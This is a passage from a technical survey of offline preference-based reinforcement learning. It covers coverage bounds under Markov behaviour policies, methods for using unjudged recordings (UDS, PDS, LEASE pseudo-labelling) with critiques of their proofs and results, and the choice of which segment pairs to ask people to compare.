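These theorems don't contradict the operators' example, because they assume that the data was recorded by a single *Markov policy*, which chooses its action from the current state and step alone. The operators' archive breaks this assumption because the state at the fastening step is the same in all recordings, but the action depends on whether the pick-up was quick. A Markov policy with the same per-step frequencies would choose at random at both steps and record each of the four sequences a quarter of the time. People would then compare (a,b) with (b,a), and under reward 1 they would prefer (a,b) with probability $\Phi(2) \approx 0.88$.

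The proof by Jia and colleagues depends on this assumption. A reward model can have nearly the right total on almost every recorded trajectory and still make large errors before and after some state, if those errors cancel. But under a Markov policy, what happens after a state is independent of how the policy got there, so the errors can cancel reliably only if, for each commonly visited state, the total error before it is nearly constant and the total error after it is nearly the negative of that constant. The error at a single step must then be close to the difference between the constants of two successive states. Such errors telescope along any trajectory through these states, including trajectories of a new policy that combines the recorded steps differently. States without this property are rare in the data, so a policy with good per-step coverage also visits them rarely.

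This gives their change-of-measure lemma: the mean squared total error under a new policy is at most of order $H^3 C_{\text{sa}}$ times the mean squared total error under the behaviour policy. Ren and Xie use a sharper inequality, which they credit to Yuan and colleagues, for the square of the mean error:

$$\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\Delta(\tau)]\big)^2 \le H\, C_{\text{sa}}\; \mathbb{E}_{b}\big[\Delta(\tau)^2\big],$$

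where $\mathbb{E}_b$ is the average over the behaviour policy's trajectories.

A short calculation proves it. Let $\delta$ be the reward error at each step. Let $q_h(s,a)$ be the expected sum of errors from step $h$ onwards if the behaviour policy chooses all later actions, and let $v_h(s)$ be the average of $q_h(s,a)$ over the behaviour policy's actions. Define $u_1 = q_1$ and $u_h = q_h - v_h$ for later steps. The total error on any trajectory is then

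$$\Delta(\tau) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} u_h(s_h,a_h) + \sum_{h=1}^{H-1} \Big( v_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[v_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) \mid s_h,a_h\big] \Big).$$

The second sum is luck in the transitions, which averages to zero under every policy. Under a Markov behaviour policy, each $u_h$ after the first also averages to zero given everything that happened before step $h$. All products of different terms then average to zero, so $\mathbb{E}_b[\Delta^2]$ is at least $\sum_h \mathbb{E}_b[u_h^2]$. Under the new policy, the mean of $\Delta$ is the sum of the means of the $u_h$, and therefore

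$$\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\Delta]\big)^2 \le H \sum_h \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[u_h^2\big] \le H\,C_{\text{sa}} \sum_h \mathbb{E}_b\big[u_h^2\big] \le H\,C_{\text{sa}}\,\mathbb{E}_b\big[\Delta^2\big].$$

The density ratio enters one step at a time because each $u_h$ depends on a single state-action pair.

In the operators' data, the products do not average to zero. Suppose reward 1 is true and the model learned reward 2. With both operators' recordings pooled, $u_1$ is −1 for a quick pick-up and +1 for a careful one, and $u_2$ is +1 for quick fastening and −1 for careful fastening. In both recorded sequences, $u_1$ and $u_2$ have opposite signs, so their product is always −1 and the total error is zero. If the choices at both steps were random, the mean squared total error would be 2, and comparisons would reveal it.

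The inequality also connects the later results to FREEHAND. Suppose one Markov policy recorded both trajectories in every pair, the same policy serves as the reference, and all candidates assign rewards to single steps. The mean squared difference between the two errors in a pair is twice the variance of $\Delta$. Applying the inequality to $\Delta$ minus its average gives

$$C_r \le \sqrt{\frac{H\, C_{\text{sa}}}{2}}.$$

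With 20 random binary choices, this limits $C_r^2$ to 20, whereas the trajectory ratio limits it only to about a million. The number of labels required by FREEHAND's guarantee is proportional to $C_r^2$, so the guarantee already required far fewer labels for such data than the trajectory ratio implies.

### The price of judging whole trajectories

Ren and Xie prove that no algorithm can improve on the $H^2/\sqrt n$ rate for whole-trajectory scores in general. At this rate, doubling the number of steps multiplies the trajectories needed for a given value gap by 16. Their hard tasks have a single state at each step, two actions, deterministic transitions and $C_{\text{sa}} \le 2$. Zhan and colleagues show that learning is impossible in an equally simple environment, but with Markov data more trajectories do reduce the gap. For data with a reward at every step, the known lower bound on the number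 of trajectories grows as $H^3$ instead of $H^4$, so replacing $H$ scores with one total raises the bound by a factor of $H$.

Their algorithm, OPAC, alternates between a pessimistic critic and a policy update. For the current policy $\pi$, it chooses a critic $f$ and a reward function together by minimising

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_D\big[f_h(s_h, \pi) - f_h(s_h, a_h)\big] + \beta \cdot (\text{Bellman error}) + \beta \cdot (\text{reward-fitting loss}),$$

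where $f_h(s_h,\pi)$ is the critic's average value over the actions of $\pi$. If the critic satisfies the Bellman equation, the first sum is an estimate of how much more $\pi$ earns than the behaviour policy. Minimising it makes this lead as small as the recordings and labels allow, much as FREEHAND does with its reference. The policy then shifts towards actions with higher critic values, and the cycle repeats. Unlike FREEHAND, OPAC needs no model of the transitions, but the proof requires critics flexible enough to represent, at least approximately, the Bellman targets for every candidate reward.

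For comparisons, the guarantee keeps the $H^2\sqrt{C_{\text{sa}}/n}$ term but multiplies it by a constant that depends on the preference model over the possible range of returns. Ren and Xie treat the preference model as fixed, so their guarantee may be weaker than it looks. Jia and colleagues' corresponding guarantee has a factor of $V e^{2V}$, where $V$ is the largest possible return, which is about 110,000 for $V = 5$. They regard this exponential growth as inherent in the Bradley–Terry model. The polynomial rate is therefore informative mainly when returns are close enough that people sometimes disagree.

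Pessimism still matters with Markov data. Jia and colleagues also analyse simply fitting a reward model, relabelling the data with it and running an offline learner. The guarantee for this method requires good per-step coverage of every policy the learner might output, because the reward model stays fixed while the policy exploits its errors. For whole-trajectory scores, they show that a pessimistic, model-based algorithm needs coverage of only the optimal policy.

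Real archives probably don't often satisfy the Markov assumption, since they tend to combine recordings from several operators, controllers or stages of training. The same argument still works if one of these policies covers the optimal policy by itself. If that policy supplied a fraction $w$ of the recordings, the argument applies to its share, and the bound on the squared error grows by a factor of only $1/w$. The dangerous case is an optimal policy that combines habits of different operators, none of whom ever shows the combination. This case matters because offline reinforcement learning is supposed to be good at joining pieces of different trajectories. The output of OPAC is also a mixture, which draws one of its policies at the start of each episode and keeps it to the end, so recordings of it would not generally satisfy the theorem's assumption.

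Adding the operator's identity or the full history to the state makes the behaviour policy Markov but worsens coverage. "Careful fastening after a quick pick-up" becomes a separate state-action pair, which never appears in the data. Jia and colleagues note the same effect in language models when each token is an action. The state is then the entire text so far, so covering the last state-action pair means covering the whole trajectory, and per-step coverage loses its advantage.

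### Comparing single actions

People could instead compare two actions in the same state. Zhan and colleagues analyse this option, assuming that a person prefers action $a^1$ to $a^0$ with probability $\Phi(Q^*(s,a^1) - Q^*(s,a^0))$, so the preference depends on each action's expected return when all later actions are optimal. Maximum likelihood then estimates the optimal advantages, and the policy picks the action with the highest estimate in each state.

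This method doesn't use pessimism, but it needs more from the data within each state. The comparisons must cover the states that the optimal policy visits, include the optimal action in each, and give every alternative a reasonable chance of appearing. If the learner picks the right action in nearly all of these states, it stays on the optimal policy's path and rarely reaches states missing from the data. When the best action is better than every other by a clear margin, the number of labels needed for a value gap of $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for whole trajectories.

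The judged differences also span a much smaller range. In a task of 100 steps, returns may differ by 100, while a single wrong action might reduce the return by at most 2. The factor $\kappa$ is then about 10 instead of roughly $10^{43}$. These theoretical advantages are large, but in practice the judge has to foresee the long-run effects of one action, and an archive of robot recordings seldom contains two different actions from exactly the same state.

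### Where pessimism does not help

Pessimism accounts for the uncertainty that comes from having few comparisons, but it does not correct judgements that are consistently wrong. Suppose the judges always overrate smooth-looking movement. More labels shrink the confidence set around a reward function that also overrates it, until the set no longer contains the true reward. The first inequality in FREEHAND's proof then fails, and worst-case planning over this small set produces a policy that favours smooth-looking movement too much. The same problem arises if the class of candidate rewards does not contain the true one.

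Ren and Xie (2026) show another limit with "all-success" tasks, in which a trajectory earns 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise, so the return is the product of the steps' rewards instead of their sum. One example is a lock with $H$ two-position switches that opens only if every switch is in its correct position. Recordings from a single Markov policy that sets each switch at random have $C_{\text{sa}} = 2$, but nearly all of them fail, and each failure rules out only one of the $2^H$ combinations.

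They prove that in tasks of this kind, the expected value gap of any offline learner is, in the worst case, at least

$$\tfrac14\big(1 - n \cdot 2^{1-H}\big).$$

With 20 steps and 100,000 scored trajectories, this is about 0.20 out of a possible 1. A pessimistic learner has no basis for choosing among untried combinations, since they all have the same worst-case return of 0. Comparisons would be no more useful than scores, because nearly every pair would contain two failures. If the judges gave credit for each correct switch, the return would be a sum again and the $H^2\sqrt{C_{\text{sa}}/n}$ guarantee would apply. Whether people reward partial progress can therefore matter more than how cautious the algorithm is.

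In one-step tasks, a system can avoid much of the coverage problem by choosing only among answers that the behaviour policy generates. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies this approach for answers that are either good or bad. The behaviour policy produces a good answer with probability at least $g$. The training data are groups of $k$ answers with the good ones marked, which is more informative than a preference label. The system learns to compare two answers, then runs a tournament among $k$ new answers to a new prompt to pick a good one. The new answers come from the same distribution as the training answers, so the system never has to extrapolate to a different policy.

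Even with good coverage, learning can fail if the class of possible reward functions is too rich. Hanneke and colleagues measure richness by the largest number of answer pairs for which the class contains a reward function for every possible pattern of winners. They prove that learning is possible exactly when this number is finite. The group must also be large enough to contain a good answer. If each answer is good with probability $g$, a group of $k \ge \frac1g \log\frac1\varepsilon$ answers contains a good one with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. For $g = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 47 answers. For the lock with 20 switches, where a random attempt succeeds about once in a million, the formula gives 4.8 million attempts at the same $\varepsilon$.

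## Training on recordings that nobody judged

Unjudged recordings reduce the critic's own error, $e$, and can reveal routes that the judged segments don't contain. For example, a few comparisons may establish that a robot should end up at its charging station, while only the unjudged recordings show which corridor leads there. The reward error $\delta$ is harder to reduce this way. If nobody judged a segment that resembles driving through the corridor, more recordings of it give no information about whether people object to the robot driving there.

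An offline learner still needs a reward for every transition it trains on. The simplest choice is the same number for all of them.

### Zero rewards

*How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) considers datasets in which a small part has true numerical rewards. Its method, unlabelled data sharing (UDS), gives every unlabelled transition a reward of 0 and runs an ordinary offline learner on the combined data. Zero must be the lowest possible reward in the task, so the rewards may need to be shifted first.

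Let $f(s,a)$ be the share of a pair's occurrences that carry a true reward. The average stored reward is then $f(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, so the reward error is $-(1-f(s,a))\,r(s,a)$, which is never positive. Let $b$ be the behaviour policy of the combined data. Splitting the difference in return between $b$ and the learned policy as we earlier split the value gap gives

$$J(b) - J(\hat\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\big[d^{b}(s,a) - d^{\hat\pi}(s,a)\big]\big(1-f(s,a)\big)\,r(s,a) + \text{shortfall}.$$

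Yu and colleagues call the first term the reward bias. Their guarantee has the form

$$J(\hat\pi) \ge J(b) - \text{reward bias} - \text{sampling error} + \text{policy improvement}.$$

The sampling error grows with the square of the effective horizon and with the policy's distance from the recorded behaviour. It shrinks with the square root of the number of recordings per state. Adding unlabelled recordings reduces this error but can increase the reward bias.

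If the labelled recordings are a random sample, the bias does not change the ranking of policies. For example, if a random 1% of the recordings are labelled, UDS on average multiplies every reward by 0.01. In practice the learner may still become more cautious, because a penalty of fixed strength for leaving the recorded behaviour is now larger relative to the rewards.

UDS is also better suited to long tasks, because the reward bias grows only in proportion to the horizon. If adding the unlabelled data multiplies the number of recordings per state by the square of the horizon, the sampling error is divided by the horizon.

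Giving unlabelled data a reward of 0 can fail when the labelled data contains mostly mediocre behaviour. Suppose one action has a true reward of 0.5 and is labelled in half of its occurrences, while a better action has a true reward of 1 but appears only in the unlabelled data. Their average stored rewards are 0.25 and 0, so the learner prefers the worse action.

Yu and colleagues tested this on D4RL's one-legged hopping robot with CQL as the offline learner. The labelled part had 10,000 transitions and the unlabelled part about a million. The recordings came from an expert policy, a half-trained "medium" policy or random actions. A random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

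| Labelled | Unlabelled | Labelled part only | UDS | UDS with selection | True rewards for all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 106.1 | 112.3 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 33.2 | 38.9 |
| Medium | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 108.9 | 107.5 |
| Random | Medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 63.5 | 69.8 |
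| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 101.2 | 102.8 |

The last column helps separate the effect of wrong rewards from that of different data. Adding medium recordings to expert ones lowers the score by about 12 points even with true rewards, so zero rewards don't explain the drop. When the labelled data are medium and the unlabelled data are random, true rewards raise the score to 38.9 and zero rewards lower it to 9.9. The large gains from expert recordings probably come mostly from imitation, because a cautious learner stays close to its data and nearly all the data in those cases show expert behaviour.

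The selection step in the table keeps an unlabelled transition only if its conservative Q-value is high compared with those in the labelled part, which reduces the influence of recordings that the new policy wouldn't produce. In theory, the reward bias is smallest when the combined data are distributed in proportion to $\sqrt{d_L(s,a)\,d^\pi(s,a)}$, where $d_L$ is the distribution of the labelled part and $d^\pi$ is the occupancy of the learned policy. This favours state-action pairs that are common in both distributions. The selection step only approximates this, because occupancies are hard to estimate offline.

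UDS also did better than a reward model trained on the labelled part. On the hopping robot with expert labelled data, the reward model scored 67.6 with random unlabelled data and 51.7 with medium unlabelled data. In a medium-sized maze with a four-legged robot, UDS scored 82.7, compared with 17.2 for training on the labelled part alone and 0.0 for the reward model. Yu and colleagues' explanation is that UDS, unlike a reward model, never overrates an action, so the policy has no inflated rewards to exploit. The maze is also an easy case for UDS because the true reward is 0 everywhere except at the goal, so the zeros it assigns are nearly always correct.

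### Cautious predictions

Setting the missing rewards to zero is extremely pessimistic, because it ignores everything the labelled transitions show about similar ones. *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a less extreme method, Provable Data Sharing (PDS). It also starts from $N_0$ transitions with true rewards and $N_1$ without. The theory assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features $\phi(s,a)$.

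PDS first fits the reward weights $\hat\theta$ to the labelled part by least squares. It then gives every transition a low plausible reward,

$$\hat r(s,a) = \max\Big\{\phi(s,a)^\top\hat\theta - w\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi(s,a)},\; 0\Big\}, \qquad \Lambda = I + \sum_{i=1}^{N_0}\phi(s_i,a_i)\,\phi(s_i,a_i)^\top,$$

where $w$ sets the confidence level. Finally, a pessimistic planner learns a policy from all $N_0 + N_1$ transitions, with a separate penalty where transitions are scarce.

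The sum in $\Lambda$ runs over the labelled part only, so unlabelled data cannot reduce the penalty on the reward. If the features only identify the state-action pair, the penalty is $w/\sqrt{1+m}$, where $m$ is the number of times the pair occurs in the labelled part. With $w = 2$, a pair with 99 labelled occurrences has a penalty of 0.2. A pair with no labelled occurrences has a penalty of 2, however often it occurs in the rest of the archive. If rewards are at most 1, its reward becomes 0, as in UDS.

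With high probability $\hat r$ never exceeds $r$, and the planner's estimate $\hat V$ of the policy's predicted return isn't too high either. Therefore

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) - \hat V = \big[J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat J(\pi^*) - \hat V\big].$$

The first bracket is the reward penalty along the optimal policy's path, and the second is the transition penalty there. For rewards between 0 and 1, and without logarithms, this gives

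$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{c}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{d^3}{N_0C_0 + N_1C_1}} + \frac{4}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d^2}{N_0C_0}},$$

where $c$ is a constant. $C_0$ and $C_1$ measure how well the two parts of the data cover the optimal policy, with higher values for better coverage. When the features identify the pairs, they are the reciprocals of the concentrability coefficients used earlier.

Suppose there are 1,000 labelled transitions with coverage 0.5 and 100,000 unlabelled ones with coverage 0.1. The unlabelled data increase the sum under the first root from 500 to 10,500, so the first term shrinks by a factor of 4.6. The second term doesn't change, so the bound approaches that term as $N_1$ grows without limit. But the first term grows with the square of the effective horizon, so unlabelled data reduce the part of the bound that matters most in long tasks. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data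 Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the approach to rewards and values that are represented with kernel functions and need not be linear in fixed features.

Hu and colleagues state their theorem for another version of PDS, which plans for a single reward function, the plausible one with the lowest estimated optimal value. Their proof has a real gap, because the lemma it applies to the resulting policy holds only for a policy planned with the true reward. Suppose the labelled data fix a good action's reward at 0.5 but allow any reward from 0 to 1 for a bad one. Setting both rewards to 0.5 makes the optimal value as low as possible, but the learner may then pick the bad action, whose true reward could be 0. The pair-by-pair lower limit avoids this by giving the bad action a reward of 0.

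They also criticise UDS because its mean reward error doesn't vanish as the dataset grows. This error equals the unlabelled share of the data times the average true reward in that share. But a large mean error doesn't necessarily lead to a bad policy. If a random 1% of the data is labelled, the error is 99% of the average reward, yet the policies are still ranked correctly.

For neural networks, PDS replaces the formula with an ensemble of ten reward models. It takes their lowest prediction, subtracts $k$ times their standard deviation and sets negative results to 0. The factor $k$ is 25 times the relative drop in average predicted reward from the labelled to the unlabelled data. If the averages are 0.8 and 0.4, $k$ is 12.5. One weakness is that the penalty shrinks if the models overrate the unlabelled data, because the predicted drop is then smaller.

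Hu and colleagues combined each method with IQL. They used 50,000 labelled transitions, plus 400,000 unlabelled transitions in the medium–medium rows and 100,000 unlabelled transitions in the other rows.

| Robot | Labelled | Unlabelled | UDS | Ordinary reward model | PDS | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping | Medium | Medium | 57.3 | 68.9 | 77.8 | 67.4 |
| Hopping | Expert | Random | 53.3 | 27.9 | 42.7 | 18.1 |
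| Hopping | Random | Expert | 4.3 | 84.7 | 92.3 | 40.1 |
| Walking | Medium | Medium | 75.3 | 70.9 | 80.1 | 77.7 |
| Walking | Expert | Random | 25.7 | 2.7 | 39.5 | 22.6 |
| Walking | Random | Expert | 0.4 | 95.3 | 101.4 | 15.8 |

On the hopping robot with random labelled data and expert unlabelled data, UDS scored 4.3 here and 95.9 in the experiments of Yu and colleagues. Their expert recordings outnumbered the random ones by 100 to 1, compared with only 2 to 1 here, so a cautious learner could succeed in their experiments by copying the majority. IQL gives more weight to actions with higher stored rewards, which here were the random actions, because they kept their small true rewards while the expert ones got 0. That probably explains most of the difference.

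PDS did well across these settings, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. Hu and colleagues report two PDS scores for the walking robot with expert labelled data and random unlabelled data: 39.5 and, in an appendix, 77.6. An ordinary reward model scored 39.6 in the same setting after two passes over its training data, so stopping early can match the lower PDS score. PDS also scored higher than training on the true rewards in every row, so the scores must depend on more than the accuracy of the rewards.

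### When zero has no fixed meaning

UDS and PDS rely on observed rewards with a known minimum. Comparisons don't determine the reward's additive constant, so a reward model fitted to them has no natural zero. If the model has a tanh output, assigning a reward of 0 to an unjudged transition would place it in the middle of the range.

The constant can also change which policy is best. Suppose we apply UDS to preference data by keeping the predicted rewards of judged transitions and storing 0 for the rest. If $f(s,a)$ is the judged share and $c$ the arbitrary constant, the average stored reward is

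$$f(s,a)\,\big[\hat r(s,a) + c\big].$$

The effect of $c$ varies with $f$. Suppose one action has $f = 0.5$ and a predicted reward of 0.3, and another has $f = 0.2$ and a predicted reward of 0.9. At $c = 0$ the averages are 0.15 and 0.18, so the second action looks better. At $c = 1$ they are 0.65 and 0.38, so the first looks better. A large $c$ draws the policy toward whatever people happened to judge, whether it was good or bad.

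Like the pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues, PDS needs a reference behaviour, so that the learner can calculate the lowest plausible lead of each transition over the reference. The learner must not raise negative leads to 0, because that would rate every unfamiliar transition as highly as the reference. The uncertainty now comes from differences between segments, so the factor $\kappa$ returns, along with the problem of dividing one label among many steps.

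The archive should still reduce the transition part of the bound, but existing guarantees for comparisons don't always cover training on it. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, the preference version of OPAC trains its critic only on the $2n$ trajectories in the judged pairs.

Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, fix the zero point differently. They take recordings known to be poor, label every transition with the environment's minimum reward, and train the reward model on these labels before collecting human feedback. The model therefore starts out giving poor behaviour low rewards. This method requires knowing the minimum reward and that the recordings are poor, neither of which ordinary preference data provide. Someone must still judge the recordings to be poor,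 but this takes little effort because one judgement covers thousands of transitions.

### Labels from the reward model itself

*Pseudo-labelling* trains the reward model on unlabelled data. The model predicts which of two unjudged segments a person would prefer, then trains on that prediction as if it were a human answer. *SURF* (2022) applied this to online preference-based learning, using a pseudo-label only when the model's confidence exceeded a threshold, because wrong labels can significantly degrade training.

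A pseudo-label comes from the reward model's own prediction, so it adds no human judgement. Suppose the model gives one segment a 90% chance of being preferred, which corresponds to a lead of 2.2 in summed reward. If this is right, one in ten people would prefer the other segment, and training on enough human labels would keep the predicted lead near 2.2. The pseudo-label is always the segment with the higher predicted reward, so training on it pushes the lead higher. This can still help if behaviour falls into distinct groups, because training extends the model's judgement of each group to similar segments, but only if the model has correctly identified the better group. Otherwise, training extends the error to those segments too.

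Liu and colleagues brought pseudo-labels to the offline setting with LEASE, which creates its unjudged segments in a learned simulation:

1. Train several transition models on the archive and three reward models on the human labels.
2. Let the current policy act in the transition models to produce pairs of simulated segments.
3. Label each pair with the segment that the reward models favour on average. Keep the pair only if the average probability of that choice is high and the three models' probabilities have a small standard deviation.
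4. Refit the reward models to the human labels and the remaining pseudo-labels.
5. Train the policy on the archive with the new predicted rewards, and regularly return to step 2.

The confidence threshold was 0.85 for locomotion and 0.95 for a simulated robot hand. The limit on the standard deviation was 0.05 with CQL and 0.08 with IQL.

These filters miss errors that all three models share. In the two-action example, the model predicts a reward of 1 for the bad action and 0.5 for the good one. Over ten steps, the bad action's predicted total is 5 higher, so the model predicts with probability 0.993 that a person would prefer it. If the other two models make the same error, the pair passes both filters. Such errors may even become more common in the training data, because the policy moves towards overrated behaviour and then generates more simulated segments of it. Nobody judges these segments,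 so training on them reinforces the reward model's error. The three models also train on the same pseudo-labels, which may bring their predictions closer together without making them more accurate.

Liu and colleagues tested the filters on three robot-hand datasets. Using both filters raised the share of correct pseudo-labels from 85.4% to 87.4%. The article's text reports larger gains, but they don't match its table.

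The main experiments compare 100 labels with 2,000. Crowd workers supplied the locomotion labels, and the researchers computed the robot-hand labels from the true reward. Each reported result is an average over six datasets.

| Task | Learner | 2,000 labels | 100 labels | LEASE, 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | CQL | 64.5 | 59.4 | 64.4 |
| Locomotion | IQL | 77.9 | 65.2 | 66.4 |
| Robot hand | CQL | 63.0 | 59.4 | 61.5 |
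| Robot hand | IQL | 70.1 | 67.1 | 71.3 |

LEASE nearly matches the results for 2,000 labels in three of the four rows, but the comparison overstates the benefit of LEASE because those results come from an earlier implementation with different network settings. When Liu and colleagues ran that implementation with 100 labels and CQL, it averaged 62.8 on locomotion, which reduces the advantage of LEASE from 5.0 points to 1.6. The remaining lead comes from one walking-robot dataset, where LEASE scored 98.6 with a standard deviation of 18.1. On the other five datasets, LEASE averaged 57.6 and the earlier implementation 58.0.

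Pseudo-labels also helped least on the datasets where more human labels raised scores most. On a running robot's dataset of mixed medium and expert recordings, IQL scored 91.0 with 2,000 labels, 59.1 with 100 and 60.2 with LEASE. On the corresponding hopping dataset, the scores were 94.3, 56.0 and 55.9. Liu and colleagues think the expert recordings are too narrow for the simulated segments to add variety. On many of the other datasets, the number of labels hardly affected the result. With CQL on locomotion, LEASE averaged 63.6 with 20 labels, 0.8 points less than with 100.

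The filters did matter. On the same running dataset, IQL scored 59.1 without pseudo-labels and 54.5 with unfiltered ones.

Pseudo-labels can add information if they draw on something other than the reward model. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) compare recordings using the internal features of large models trained on video. They align the recordings with optimal transport, which matches two collections with the least total mismatch, and use the alignments to extend a handful of human answers to unjudged behaviour. They report better results than earlier offline methods when labels are few, and useful rewards on real robots. The video model supplies knowledge about which behaviours look alike, but the labels can still be wrong if people judge those behaviours differently, as they might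 with a gentle grip and a crushing one that look nearly identical on camera.

### What the bound on the reward model shows

Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for the filters. Let $\eta$ be the share of wrong pseudo-labels and $\Omega$ the largest possible loss on any pair. With $N_l$ human labels and $N_u$ pseudo-labels, they bound the reward model's expected loss, with probability at least $1-p$, by

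$$\text{training loss} + \eta\,\Omega + 4\,\mathfrak{R} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/p)}{2(N_l+N_u)}}.$$

The term $\mathfrak R$ measures how easily the class of reward models can fit random noise. Adding pseudo-labels shrinks the last term but not $\eta\,\Omega$. With $p = 0.05$, increasing the number of labels from 100 to 10,100 reduces the last term from 0.41 to 0.04.

Wrong labels can cancel this gain. Liu and colleagues argue that choosing confident predictions keeps $\Omega$ from becoming large. This holds for the loss on the pseudo-label, but $\Omega$ must also bound the loss on the true label, which increases with confidence when the pseudo-label is wrong. At a confidence of 0.95, a wrong pseudo-label implies a true loss of at least $\log 20 \approx 3.0$. With the measured error rate of 12.6%, $\eta\,\Omega$ is at least 0.38, slightly more than the 0.37 reduction in the last term. The noise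 term may also shrink, so the overall bound could still improve, but a stricter filter helps only if it lowers $\eta$ faster than it raises $\Omega$.

The bound also assumes that human-labelled and simulated pairs are independent draws from one distribution, but the current policy generates the simulated pairs, and the filter removes those that are difficult for the reward model. A low loss on the remaining pairs is therefore weak evidence of a low loss on the whole distribution.

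### Examining the policy bound

The second theorem concerns the policy. It compares the learned policy with the behaviour policy $b$ rather than the optimal one:

$$J(b) - J(\hat\pi) \le \xi + \frac{1+\mathscr C(\hat\pi)}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_n, \qquad \mathscr C(\hat\pi) = \left|\frac{\mathbb E_{d^{\hat\pi}}[\delta]}{\mathbb E_{d^b}[\delta]}\right|.$$

Here $\xi$ is the offline learner's own shortfall, and $\varepsilon_n$ is a claimed limit on the absolute value of the mean reward error on the data. Even if the bound were correct, it would guarantee little, because a policy that imitates the recordings well earns about $J(b)$ without any preference labels. The proof of the limit $\varepsilon_n$ also covers only a reward model trained on human labels, so it does not show that pseudo-labels improve the policy.

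The coefficient $\mathscr C$ is the ratio of signed mean errors, which equals 100 in the two-action example. Setting $\xi = 0$ and replacing $\varepsilon_n$ with the actual mean error on the data, 0.01, gives a bound of 10.1, while the learned policy earns 4.95 less than the behaviour policy. If the model also underrates the common action by about 0.0101, the errors on the data cancel and $\mathscr C$ requires dividing by zero, but the learned policy is as bad as before.

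Adding an arbitrary constant to the reward has the opposite effect. Adding 10 to every predicted reward in the original example changes the coefficient $\mathscr C$ to $11/10.01 \approx 1.1$, which suggests almost perfect coverage, although the learned policy still always picks the bad action. The coefficient also depends on the fitted reward model, and therefore on the number of labels, but Liu and colleagues treat it as fixed when they calculate how many labels a given accuracy requires. If more labels reduce the mean error on the data faster than the error under the policy, $\mathscr C$ grows and the predicted improvement in accuracy may never occur.

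There is a more basic problem in the proof of $\varepsilon_n$, which has to get from errors in preference probabilities to errors in the reward of single steps. Let $\Delta^0$ and $\Delta^1$ be the total reward errors on the two segments of a pair, and let $q$ be the preference probability. For small errors, the calculus is

$$\text{change in } q \approx q(1-q)\,\big(\Delta^1 - \Delta^0\big).$$

The proof replaces the difference with a sum and claims that the size of the change is at least $\tfrac14\,|\Delta^1 + \Delta^0|$. The replacement and the claim are both wrong. If the predicted reward is too high by the same constant at every step, the probabilities are exactly right but the sum of the errors is not zero. No number of labels can then make the mean reward error small, so the claimed bound on that error is false.

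The factor of one quarter is also the largest value of $q(1-q)$, but a lower bound needs the smallest. When one segment leads by 5, $q(1-q)$ is about 0.0066, nearly 38 times smaller. A correct argument would include the factor $\kappa$, as FREEHAND's guarantee does. The LEASE bound omits $\kappa$ because of this mistake, so the omission doesn't mean that LEASE needs fewer labels.

The last step of the argument averages over all the time steps in the judged segments as if they were independent. But consecutive time steps are not independent, and the reward model was fitted to the same segments. Averaging this way makes $\varepsilon_n$ shrink as segments get longer, although a longer segment still has only one label for all its time steps.

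For segments of a single step, a correct bound can be built from differences. Let $\rho = d^{\hat\pi}/d^b$ be the density ratio, and let $\varepsilon_{\text{pair}}$ be the root mean squared error in the predicted reward difference between two independently drawn recorded steps. The standard deviation of $\delta$ on the data is then $\varepsilon_{\text{pair}}/\sqrt2$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

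$$J(b) - J(\hat\pi) \le \xi + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\sqrt{\mathbb E_{d^b}[\rho^2] - 1}\;\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{pair}}}{\sqrt2}.$$

An added constant cancels from $\varepsilon_{\text{pair}}$, and errors of opposite sign no longer cause a division by zero. In the two-action example, the root containing $\rho$ is 9.95 and the standard deviation is 0.0995, so the second term is 9.9. Comparisons can limit $\varepsilon_{\text{pair}}$, but the limit includes a factor $\kappa$. For longer segments, a further assumption is necessary, such as that the recordings come from a single Markov policy.

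## Choosing which recordings people should judge

A preference label is most useful when it reduces uncertainty about behaviour a good policy might show. With pessimistic training, the bound on the value gap depends only on reward errors along the optimal policy's path. In an example from *OPRIDE*, two actions end the episode and have unknown rewards between −1 and 1, while two others earn nothing immediately but lead to states with high returns. The reward model is least certain about the actions that end the episode, but asking people to compare those two cannot improve the policy, which should take neither.

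Nobody knows which states the optimal policy visits before knowing the reward, so selection methods work in rounds. They fit a provisional reward model to the answers so far, use it to choose the next question, and refit it with the new answer included.

### Pairs on which reward models disagree

OPRL (Offline Preference-based Reward Learning), by Shin and colleagues, chooses questions based only on uncertainty, not on where a good policy would go. It first fits an ensemble of networks, seven by default, to the answers to a few random questions. It then samples many pairs of segments from the archive, scores each pair, and selects the highest-scoring one for people to judge.

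One possible score is disagreement, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of networks that predict a preference for the first segment. Another is the information that the answer should provide about the reward model. If network $m$ of $M$ gives the first segment a probability $q_m$ of being preferred, this is

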